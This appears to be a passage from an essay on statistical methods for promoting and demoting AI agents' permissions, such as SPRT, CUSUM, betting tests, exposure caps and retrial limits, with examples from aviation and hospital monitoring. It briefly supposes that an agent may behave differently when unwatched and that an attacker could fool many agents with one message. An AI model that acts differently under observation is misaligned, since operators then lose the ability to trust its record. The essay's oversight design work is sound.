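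Simulation can also speed up the count. Butler and Finelli found that the expected test time falls to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight software handles about ten inputs a second, but an AI agent is closer to the slower system. If a simulated refund takes ten seconds, 100 copies of the agent could work through 300,000 in under nine hours, and software could check whether any copy emptied the account. But the simulated cases must include whatever would trigger the error in real work, at the right frequency, and this is hard to verify for an error that nobody has seen.

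### Extending operation in stages

Operators usually can't prove that a system is safe for its whole life, but they may need only enough confidence for the next few months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a 2014 paper, applies this idea to aircraft. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and, if it succeeds, may make hundreds of millions of flights over its life. The first certificate needs to cover only the small fleet that will fly in the first six months. If nothing goes wrong, those flights become evidence for a larger fleet.

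In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how far a record of safe operation supports a forecast of future safety. They start with the probability, before operation begins, that the system is incapable of the accident in question, which must come from its design and earlier checks. They make no assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, and instead use the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. That rate is low enough that the system could have survived so far, but high enough that it could soon fail.

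The result is a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level. For a level of 95%, and 1,000 actions so far without an accident, their table implies the following:

| Prior probability that the accident is impossible | Further actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |
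| 95% | 100,000 |

An operator with a prior probability of 90% could let the agent take 3,000 more actions and then recalculate. After 4,000 clean actions in total, it could allow another 12,000. A longer clean record lets the operator allow more actions before recalculating, but most of its confidence comes from the prior. In the last row, the operator was almost confident enough before the agent had taken any action.

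The allowance runs out sooner when sales are growing. With a prior probability of 90%, a shop with constant sales can run the agent for another three times as long as it has already run. If sales grow steadily from zero, the same number of actions lasts only as long as the agent has already run. Bishop and colleagues therefore suggest raising volume in steps when the horizon becomes uncomfortably short.

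The method's weak point is the prior. If the prior of 90% is correct, the chance that the agent ever causes the accident is at most 10%, however many stages the operator adds. If the designers were overconfident, the early stages expose real customers to a risk that nobody measured. Bishop and colleagues expect the method to suit simple vehicles in protected places, such as a driverless truck in a mine, much better than cars on public roads. Language-model agents that read customers' emails seem more like the cars than the truck.

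A prior is easier to defend when it concerns the ordinary software around the agent. A shop might reasonably be 95% sure that its payment system will reject any refund larger than the order, because programmers can inspect and test that rule directly. The shop has much less basis for being 95% sure that a model will never attempt such a refund.

### Reversible actions, caps and permissions that no record earns

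When testing can't exclude a severe error, the operator can make the error less harmful, for example by letting the agent act alone only where someone can undo the result. The shop could hold each payment for 48 hours or issue store credit that it can cancel. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Customers will complain about a refund that is too small, but few will report one that is too large, and a 10% audit misses nine in ten overpayments.

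An exposure cap limits losses even when individual mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose the payment system limits the agent to $2,000 a day, and an accountant checks the totals every week and can stop the agent. The agent can then lose at most $14,000 between checks, so the shop no longer has to guess the worst possible loss. If a false promotion would last no longer than a week, the formula gives an alpha of about 1.3%, and a flawless agent needs 105 clean refunds to be promoted.

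Caps fail in two situations. A single action, such as publishing the payroll file, may do more harm than any sensible cap allows. Many capped agents may also fail together. If 100 branches use the same model and an attacker finds one message that fools it, their combined loss could reach $1.4 million in a week, so the operator needs to cap the total loss as well as each agent's.

For actions that nobody can undo or cap, Taneja and Weber's rule of never granting permission based on an agent's record seems right. The rule also adds little work. An agent that asks to delete a customer database once a month creates only one review a month, so promoting it would save very little labour. It would also take decades to collect a few hundred clean requests.

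The harder cases are frequent actions with a tiny chance of disaster, such as driving or running commands on a company's live servers. A person can't carefully review each action, and no feasible track record is long enough to rule out a disaster. Regulators in other industries rely on evidence from outside the record. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities assess software by asking for proof of good development practice instead of failure statistics, while Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good production and independent checks that include statistical testing. The nuclear approach looks more suitable for AI agents, because good development practice is a less reliable guide to the behavior of a trained model than to that of conventional code.

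Human approval doesn't eliminate the risk either, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. Approval of a rare action is probably more reliable than in that experiment if the request looks different from routine ones and goes to someone who reviews few others.

### When developers choose what to submit

The cost formula treats q, the share of unfit candidates, as fixed. But an easy test may attract more unfit candidates, because a developer with a poor agent has more to gain by trying it.

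*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for drugs, where the "agent" is the company applying for approval. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and gives an ineffective drug a 5% chance of approval. A company that tests a drug it knows is ineffective loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but earns $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. If companies submitted 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs had an 80% chance of approval, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

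Let C be the cost of applying and R the reward for approval. Knowingly submitting an unfit product doesn't pay, on average, if

alpha ≤ C / R.

Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants gets the best worst-case result by making it unprofitable to submit ineffective products. They criticise Isakov and colleagues, who proposed looser drug trials, for not considering how a higher alpha would change what companies submit. If an approved drug were worth $10 billion and the trials cost $50 million, a company testing a placebo would lose about $44 million on average if approval required two significant trials, but would gain about $444 million if one success in two trials were enough.

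The condition is hard to meet for software, where a new attempt can cost very little. If a vendor earns $50,000 when the shop promotes its agent and spends $20 on rewriting the prompt, alpha would have to be at most 0.04%. At 5%, each hopeless attempt would earn the vendor almost $2,500 on average. If the shop charged $500 for the test, roughly the cost of 255 reviews, an alpha of 1% would remove the profit. The camera shop's cost-based threshold of 0.19% is stricter than that, so it would deter the vendor once the fee is in place. In general, an operator should use the lower of the two limits.

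A fee may also discourage small vendors with good agents, and a company can't easily charge its own staff. It could instead limit how often each team may submit, or deduct the cost of reviews from the team's budget.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to applicants who can watch the results and stop at any time. When the applicant receives a single payment at the end, submitting an unfit product is unprofitable under every stopping rule if and only if the payment divided by the entry cost is an e-process. In the refund test, the payment could be the fee multiplied by the sceptic's wealth.

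Their version with several payments suits permission levels. The operator sets milestones and grants something of value the first time the wealth reaches each one. By Ville's inequality, a reward of r at a wealth of a is worth at most r/a to the vendor of an unfit agent. These amounts must add up to no more than the entry cost. With a $500 fee, the shop could offer:

| Wealth reached | Clean refunds for a flawless agent | Added value of the new permission level to the vendor | Most that an unfit agent's vendor can expect from it |
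|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | $2,000 | $100 |
| 100 | 112 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 168 | $300,000 | $300 |

The vendor of a good agent starts earning after 73 refunds, but the valuable contract requires much stronger evidence. The limits are somewhat cautious because the calculation assumes the vendor keeps every reward, whereas the shop can demote the agent and stop paying.

These models assume that applicants know whether their product is unfit and care only about profit. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know this for certain, and that lawsuits and damaged reputations also deter them. Developers of AI agents are often just as unsure, and many will submit poor agents in good faith. The fee gives them a reason to test their agents first, but the shop still needs a strict alpha because developers will still submit some unfit agents.

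## Running promotion and demotion together

An operator who can both grant and withdraw a permission needs the promotion test and the monitor to work as one cycle. The refund shop starts with a supervised trial, in which staff review every refund and update the SPRT with the results. If the SPRT reaches its upper boundary, the shop promotes the agent, cuts the audit rate to 10% and starts a CUSUM at zero. If the CUSUM reaches 6.9, the shop restores full review the same day. Staff then look for a cause, fix it if they can, and put the agent through another supervised trial.

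Each stage should start with an empty record. The monitor stops when an agent's work looks worst, so counting the same errors again in the retrial would bias it against the agent. A fresh trial usually corrects a false demotion, because an agent at the good rate passes 94% of the time. Including occasional second attempts, such an agent needs about 112 reviews to regain its level, or $224 at $2 each.

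### Which test to use at which stage

The table compares the four methods using the figures already worked out for the refund agent:

| | SPRT | Alpha spending | E-process | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Is the agent fit or unfit? | Is the evidence strong enough at this meeting? | Has the evidence of fitness become strong enough yet? | Has the agent got worse at some unknown time? |
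| Error controlled | False promotion (5.03%) and missed promotion (6.0%) | False promotion over five meetings (4.95%) | False promotion at any time (4.93%) | Frequency of false demotions: at least 1,000 checks apart on average |
| Schedule needed | None | A planned maximum, here 250 refunds | None | None |
| Response to drift | Poor: 50 clean refunds before a change give a 5% agent a 42% chance of promotion | Poor: old refunds count as much as new ones | Poor: used for demotion after 500 good refunds, it takes nearly 400 more to detect a rise to 5% | Good: it detects a rise to 5% after 158 checks |
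| Data needed | 105 reviews for a 1% agent, 62 for a 5% agent | 143 for a 1% agent, 247 for a 5% agent | 122 for a 1% agent, no limit for a 5% agent | A steady supply of checks for as long as the agent works alone |

For most operators the SPRT is probably the best promotion test, because it is quick and can also refuse an agent promotion. Alpha spending suits a board that meets monthly, and an e-process suits an operator who expects to change the plan. Only the CUSUM is a good monitor after promotion.

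### An unfit agent with unlimited retrials

The SPRT gives an agent with a 5% error rate about a 5% chance of promotion per trial, but the cycle lets it try again after each refusal. It will need about 20 trials on average, with 62 reviews each. Once promoted, it works alone until the CUSUM catches it, then returns to trial. The long-run averages, with a 10% audit rate and no limit on retrials, are:

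| True error rate | Reviewed refunds per promotion | Refunds paid alone before demotion | Share of refunds paid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 | 700,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 253 | 8,400 | 97% |
| 5% | 1,230 | 1,580 | 56% |

The unfit agent pays more than half of its refunds without review, even though every trial stayed within its 5% limit. It rarely passes a trial, but each pass lasts a long time because staff check only one refund in ten. If the shop audited every refund, the unreviewed share would fall to 11%. Keeping the 10% audit rate but lowering the CUSUM threshold to 3.0 would reduce it to 34%.

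The better remedy is to make each trial stricter than the one before. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so the shop can give trial j an allowance of

6 × alpha / (π² × j²)

and all the allowances together never exceed alpha, however many trials there are. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, use this schedule for successive tests of an AI agent's stored answers. With the strict promotion boundary of ln(1/alpha), it gives the refund agent these limits:

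| Trial | Chance that an unfit agent has passed by now, at 5% per trial | Allowance for this trial | Limit on the chance of passing by now | Clean refunds for a flawless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.04% | 3.0% | 85 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.76% | 3.8% | 119 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.34% | 4.1% | 138 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.12% | 4.4% | 163 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 197 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.008% | 4.9% | 230 |

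The twentieth trial is 400 times as strict as the first but takes less than three times as many clean refunds.

An operator using an e-process can instead carry the old wealth into the next trial. An agent refused at a wealth of 0.1 then needs at least 129 clean refunds to reach 20, slightly more than the second trial in the table requires. This limits an unfit agent's total chance of promotion to 5% without any schedule, but a repaired agent starts with less wealth because of its predecessor's errors.

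Trials should be counted by permission and by the team seeking it, so that rewording a prompt doesn't restart the count. Over several years, that rule becomes harsh on a good agent that needs retesting after every model update. The shop could restart the count each January, which would limit the chance of promoting an unfit agent to 5% a year rather than 5% in total.

### Testing many agents or permissions

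A company that tests 100 unfit agents once each at an alpha of 5% will promote about five of them. Likewise, one agent that applies for 100 permissions it isn't fit to hold will be granted about five.

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests, as the shop did for five agents, so each of the 100 tests has an alpha of 0.05%. A flawless refund agent then needs 185 clean refunds instead of 73, and an agent with a 1% error rate needs about 310 reviews on average instead of 122.

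A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of promotions that are false. Promoting four unfit agents may be tolerable if they are among 84 promoted, but not if they are the only ones. Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004), in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*, used methods based on false discovery rates to monitor deaths at 169 hospital trusts in England and Wales from 1995 to 2000. They also had to allow for differences in death rates between hospitals caused by unmeasured differences between patients or errors in the data.

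A hospital regulator can wait for the year's figures and judge all the trusts at once. A company usually has to decide about each agent as its trial ends, which calls for an online method. One simple rule, called LOND, raises the allowance with each promotion. If the company expects 100 trials, it starts with the Bonferroni allowance and gives each new trial

0.05% × (promotions so far + 1).

The first agent needs 185 clean refunds to be promoted. After 40 promotions, a flawless agent needs 95, and after 80 it needs 78. The limits can loosen because one wrong promotion raises the false share less when many agents have been promoted. If all 100 agents are unfit, the rule is as strict as Bonferroni, because any promotion would make the false share 100%.

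Easy promotions can make the test for a risky one too loose. An agent that earns 40 permissions to read different folders would face a test about 40 times looser for permission to make payments. The company should therefore count promotions separately for each class of harm.

The limit also applies only to the average share of false promotions across batches. If all 100 agents run on one model and their trials use the same orders, they may nearly all pass or nearly all fail together. The average can then stay below 5% even if a batch occasionally includes dozens of unfit agents who are promoted.

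A company that sets alpha from its costs may not need either correction. Five false promotions at $4,200 each cost $21,000, but the company already weighed each loss against the cost of further reviews when it set alpha. Correcting for the number of tests makes more sense when a single false promotion could cause most of the damage, for example because every agent can access the same bank account.

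### Oscillation and cool-down periods

An agent may also move back and forth between levels even if its error rate stays constant. Suppose the shop reviews 50 refunds a week and sets the agent's level each Monday, allowing it to act alone if last week's refunds included at most one error. An agent with a 1% error rate would change level about once every six weeks, and one with a 2.5% rate about once every two weeks.

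Such a rule uses the same line for promotion and demotion, so chance alone moves an agent across it. The SPRT and CUSUM leave a gap between the two decisions. The shop grants the permission only on strong evidence for a rate of 1% over 5%, and withdraws it only on strong evidence for the reverse. This gap, called hysteresis, also keeps thermostats from switching the heating on and off every minute. Even with every refund audited, the 2.5% agent changes level only about once every 11 weeks. With a 10% audit rate, a full cycle takes more than three years.

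A cool-down period, a minimum wait between a demotion or refusal and the next trial, slows the cycle further. It gives staff time to find out what went wrong and limits how many trials an unfit agent gets. But four trials a year at 5% each still give that agent a 19% chance of promotion, so the shop should use cool-downs alongside shrinking allowances.

The cool-down after a demotion should be short compared with the time between false alarms. In a shop with 5,000 refunds a week, a 10% audit rate and a CUSUM threshold of 3.0, a fit agent at the good rate would be falsely demoted after about 2.3 weeks on average. A four-week cool-down would then keep it under full review for nearly two thirds of the time. With a threshold of 6.9, the same cool-down would keep it there only about 3% of the time.

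A fixed wait is also a crude way to make sure that someone has corrected the problem. If staff find and repair a broken tool on the first morning, they have little reason to delay the retrial. The shop could reserve the full cool-down for demotions that nobody can explain.

### An experiment with certification and retirement

The experiment closest to this cycle concerns stored answers instead of permissions. AI agents often store the result of a long chain of reasoning to reuse it in one step. This saves time, but if the underlying facts change, the agent keeps giving the old answer.

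Zhou and colleagues test each stored method of answering before the agent relies on it, and can retire it later. The method starts in shadow mode, where the agent reasons through each question as usual while the software also evaluates the stored answer. If the stored answers do well enough, the agent begins to use them directly. A CUSUM then monitors failures and triggers the method's retirement when it becomes outdated, after which a new candidate starts a new test.

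The researchers built a benchmark of 18,000 questions from a knowledge base, with 60 questions for each of 300 types. Each question requires two to four steps. They also made three different sequences of 24 edits to the facts. They recorded answers from five open models with at most 8 billion parameters, then replayed the records as streams of 200,000 queries, with some questions much more common than others. They ran an exact check against the knowledge base on a random 10% of answers.

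For comparison, the researchers adapted the vote counters of ExpeL and ACE, two systems that let agents learn from experience. ExpeL gives a new lesson two points, adds one for each vote in favour, subtracts one for each vote against, and deletes the lesson when its score reaches zero. ACE's software flags an item once its harmful votes equal or outnumber its helpful ones. For both, the researchers replaced the language model's votes with one vote per checked answer, so they tested only the counting rules.

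The table shows wrong answers caused by outdated memories, per 10,000 queries. The sequential tests had no warning of the edits here, which gave them the same information as the counters:

| Model | ExpeL-style counter | ACE-style counter | Sequential tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 |
| Granite-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 |
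| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 |

To isolate the effect of the monitor, the team applied each retirement rule to the same 156 memories after they had gone stale. The counters left about half of them in service at the end of the stream, while the CUSUM left 2%. The average delay, with delays cut off at 10,000 uses, was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the CUSUM.

When the software received notice of every edit, it discarded the affected memories and gave no stale answers. When only half the edits were announced, discarding memories on notice alone left 325 stale answers per 10,000 queries, and adding the CUSUM cut that to 28. For the refund shop, this supports restarting the trial after every announced change and keeping the monitor running to catch unannounced ones.

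On Qwen3-8B, the sequential tests raised accuracy from 38% with no stored answers to 65%, using 21% fewer model calls. The counters were less accurate, at 61–62%, but used even fewer calls because they trusted memories without a trial. On a second dataset, based on real changes to Wikidata between 1992 and 2016, the counters were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a version of the tests that restarts at each edit. These edits usually affected only a few percent of a memory's answers, so using a slightly outdated memory was often better than having a small model work out the answer again.

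For permissions, the comparable case is the agent that blocks cyberattacks overnight, when nobody else is there to do the work.

### Why equal votes detect slowly

Suppose a memory fails 5% of checks when healthy and 25% once an edit has made it partly stale. A counter adds one point for a failure, subtracts one for a success and never goes below zero. The stale memory still succeeds three times as often as it fails, so the count falls by half a point per check on average. It reaches the alarm threshold only through an unlikely cluster of failures.

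Zhou and colleagues prove that every counter of this kind is a CUSUM for some particular change, whether or not its designers chose one. A counter that weights successes and failures equally is the right monitor for a jump in the failure rate from 5% to 95%. For a jump from 5% to 25%, the correct weights make one failure count for about seven successes. With those weights and about 160,000 uses between false alarms, detecting the jump takes 41 uses, compared with nearly six times as many with equal weights.

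The gap in delay between the equal-vote counter and a correctly weighted monitor widens as the operator asks for fewer false alarms. The monitor's delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, while the counter's delay grows with that time raised to the power 0.373. Making false alarms 1,000 times rarer therefore multiplies the counter's delay by about 13.

Counters that let credit build up without limit are worse. An ACE-style counter has at least a 50% chance of never retiring the partly stale memory, and an ExpeL-style counter has at least an 89% chance.

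The refund agent's errors are rarer, so each one should weigh even more. In the shop's CUSUM, it takes 39 correct refunds to offset one error. If the shop gave errors and correct refunds equal weight and set the alarm threshold at two, the agent would have to make two errors in a row to trigger an alarm. That would take an average of about 10,100 checks for an agent with a 1% error rate and 420 for one with a 5% error rate. The CUSUM with a threshold of 5.0 has almost the same interval between false alarms, 10,400 checks, but detects the 5% agent after 113.

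### How often a permission can be in force

If the agent changes often enough, it will spend most of its life in trials. Zhou and colleagues summarise this problem with a number they call the certification load:

load = (rate of change × ln(1/alpha)) / (audit rate × information per check).

The information per check is K from the cost formula, or 0.0247 for a 1% refund agent. If changes come at random and each one makes the earlier evidence useless, the share of actions that must remain under review is about

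1 − e^(−load).

An agent at the good rate needs about ln(1/alpha)/0.0247 reviews to pass, or 121 for an alpha of 5%. It can work alone only if no change has arrived for at least that long, which has probability e^(−load). The researchers prove that, as alpha becomes small, no rule with the same limit on false trust can exceed this share, and that an SPRT restarted at each change achieves it.

With every refund reviewed during the trial and an alpha of 5%, the shop gets:

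| Refunds per week | Average time between changes | Share of refunds under trial |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 months | 3% |
| 50 | 6 months | 9% |
| 50 | 2 months | 24% |
| 12 | 2 months | 69% |

The camera shop's stricter alpha of 0.19% would raise the third figure from 24% to about 44%.

Splitting one permission into many makes this worse, because each gets a smaller share of the work. Common tasks pass their trials quickly, but rare ones change before there is enough evidence to trust the agent with them. Suppose demand falls with the square of a task's rank, so that the second most common task occurs a quarter as often as the first. For small loads, the total share under review is then about 1.38 times the square root of the load. Halving that share would require cutting the load to a quarter, for example by changing the model a quarter as often.

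The limit applies when the only evidence comes from checks on the agent's current work. A shop can avoid it by testing new versions on stored refunds.

### What carries over to permissions

The general methods apply to any agent whose actions someone can mark right or wrong, as does a less obvious finding about the standard an agent has to meet. Zhou and colleagues required stored answers to be more accurate than the model's own reasoning, whose accuracy they didn't know. Estimating that accuracy and using the estimate as the standard breaks the test's guaranteed limit on errors. In their example, with a nominal limit of 5%, the chance of wrongly trusting a stored answer was 34% when the estimate came from 20 runs and still 8% when it came from 1,000.

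They avoided the problem by comparing both methods on the same questions and betting on the difference. A shop that wants its agent to be "at least as good as our staff" faces the same problem, and would do better to have staff and agent handle the same refunds than to estimate the staff's error rate from a small sample and treat the estimate as exact.

The fast detection in the main experiment is less likely to carry over. Most stale memories there failed 75–90% of the time, so a few checks were enough to detect them. In one case, the CUSUM raised its alarm on the fourth checked answer after an edit. But a refund agent whose error rate rises from 1% to 5% still gets 95% of refunds right, and the shop needs 158 checks to detect the increase.

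A stored answer is also much simpler than an agent, because it stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas an agent can meet new kinds of request or behave differently when nobody is watching. The knowledge base checked the answers exactly and without model calls, while the shop's reviewers are slow and miss errors. A wrong answer in a benchmark harms nobody, so the experiment provides no evidence about actions that someone would have to undo.

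### How hospitals test trainees and monitor doctors

Medicine has used the same pair of tests on people for years. Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, developed the learning-curve CUSUM (LC-CUSUM) to decide when a trainee has become competent. Unlike an ordinary CUSUM, it starts from the assumption that performance is inadequate and signals when the trainee reaches the required standard, so it has the same null hypothesis as a promotion test.

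In *Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill*, Campbell, Hecker and colleagues (2014) used a running score to track six students learning to place intravenous catheters in a model of a dog's leg. Each success raised the score and each failure lowered it, but never below zero. With a 10% failure rate as acceptable and 25% as unacceptable, three students passed, after 26, 32 and 48 attempts. The other three had not passed after 60. With a more lenient standard of 25% and 50%, five of the six passed.

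The floor at zero stops a trainee's early failures from counting permanently, which seems fair to someone still learning, but it also lets an inadequate trainee start over any number of times. Campbell and colleagues calculated that an adequate student had an 87% chance of passing and an inadequate one a 14% chance, but both figures apply only to 60 attempts.

If the refund shop gave its betting test a floor at £1, so that the sceptic's wealth could never fall below its starting value, a 1% agent would earn promotion after about 100 reviews instead of 122. But a 5% agent would also earn it, after about 730 reviews on average, and an AI agent can make thousands of attempts. The shop could use such a test for an agent that is still learning if it set a maximum number of reviews and calculated alpha for that maximum.

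*Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* (Verhaeghe, El Hachem and colleagues, 2021) used both tests on doctors who collect eggs for fertility treatment at the university hospital in Angers, France. It applied the LC-CUSUM to seven trainees and an ordinary CUSUM to five senior physicians. Four trainees reached the standard, after treating 46 to 82 ovaries. Two of the senior physicians set off no alarms, two set off one each and one set off two.

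The study was retrospective, so its tests didn't decide who could work independently. Supervisors let the four successful trainees perform complete procedures 16, 32, 74 and 130 days before they passed the test, with a senior physician present to help with difficult cases. So the supervisors judged these trainees ready before there was enough statistical evidence to confirm it. They weren't necessarily wrong, since a test needs time to accumulate evidence even about a trainee who is already competent.

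Supervisors had also given trainees easier cases at the start, much as a refund agent might be given only domestic orders at first. Patients in procedures that a trainee and a senior shared were younger and had more follicles than the other patients.

Risk adjustment corrects for such differences by giving each case its own expected failure rate. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the odds of death have doubled. If a patient's expected risk of death is p, the log-likelihood score changes by

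ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a death

−ln(1 + p) after a survival.

A death adds 0.67 to the score if the patient's risk of dying was 2%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. A survival subtracts 0.02 at 2% risk and 0.41 at 50%. A death in a very dangerous operation therefore counts less against the hospital, and a survival counts more in its favor. The shop could score foreign refunds in a similar way, provided it was willing to accept more errors on them.

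*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied this kind of test to two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies died after heart surgery between 1984 and 1995, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 national register of heart operations was published. For Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison. The test found no significant deviation among a team of heart surgeons in London.

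The researchers chose their boundaries knowing how both scandals had ended, so a live system can't be relied on to match those dates. The 12-year range for Shipman is more informative because it came from the choice of data and comparison, which an operator also has to make before monitoring an agent.

Hospital regulators have since had to run such tests on a much larger scale. *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) discusses the organisational and technical problems of monitoring many data series across many hospital trusts. With more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths, even a very low false-alarm rate regularly produces cases for people to investigate. A company that monitors every permission of every agent will also need staff to handle its alarms.

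*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared a risk-adjusted SPRT with Massachusetts's public reports on deaths after heart bypass surgery. The test was set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%. Over 23,020 admissions and 83 hospital-years, it flagged six hospital-years at three hospitals, while the state had flagged five hospital-years at two hospitals. The researchers treated the state's classification as correct, but it was itself a statistical judgment. The comparison can therefore show whether the SPRT agrees with the official reports, but not whether either method found the hospitals that were really unsafe.
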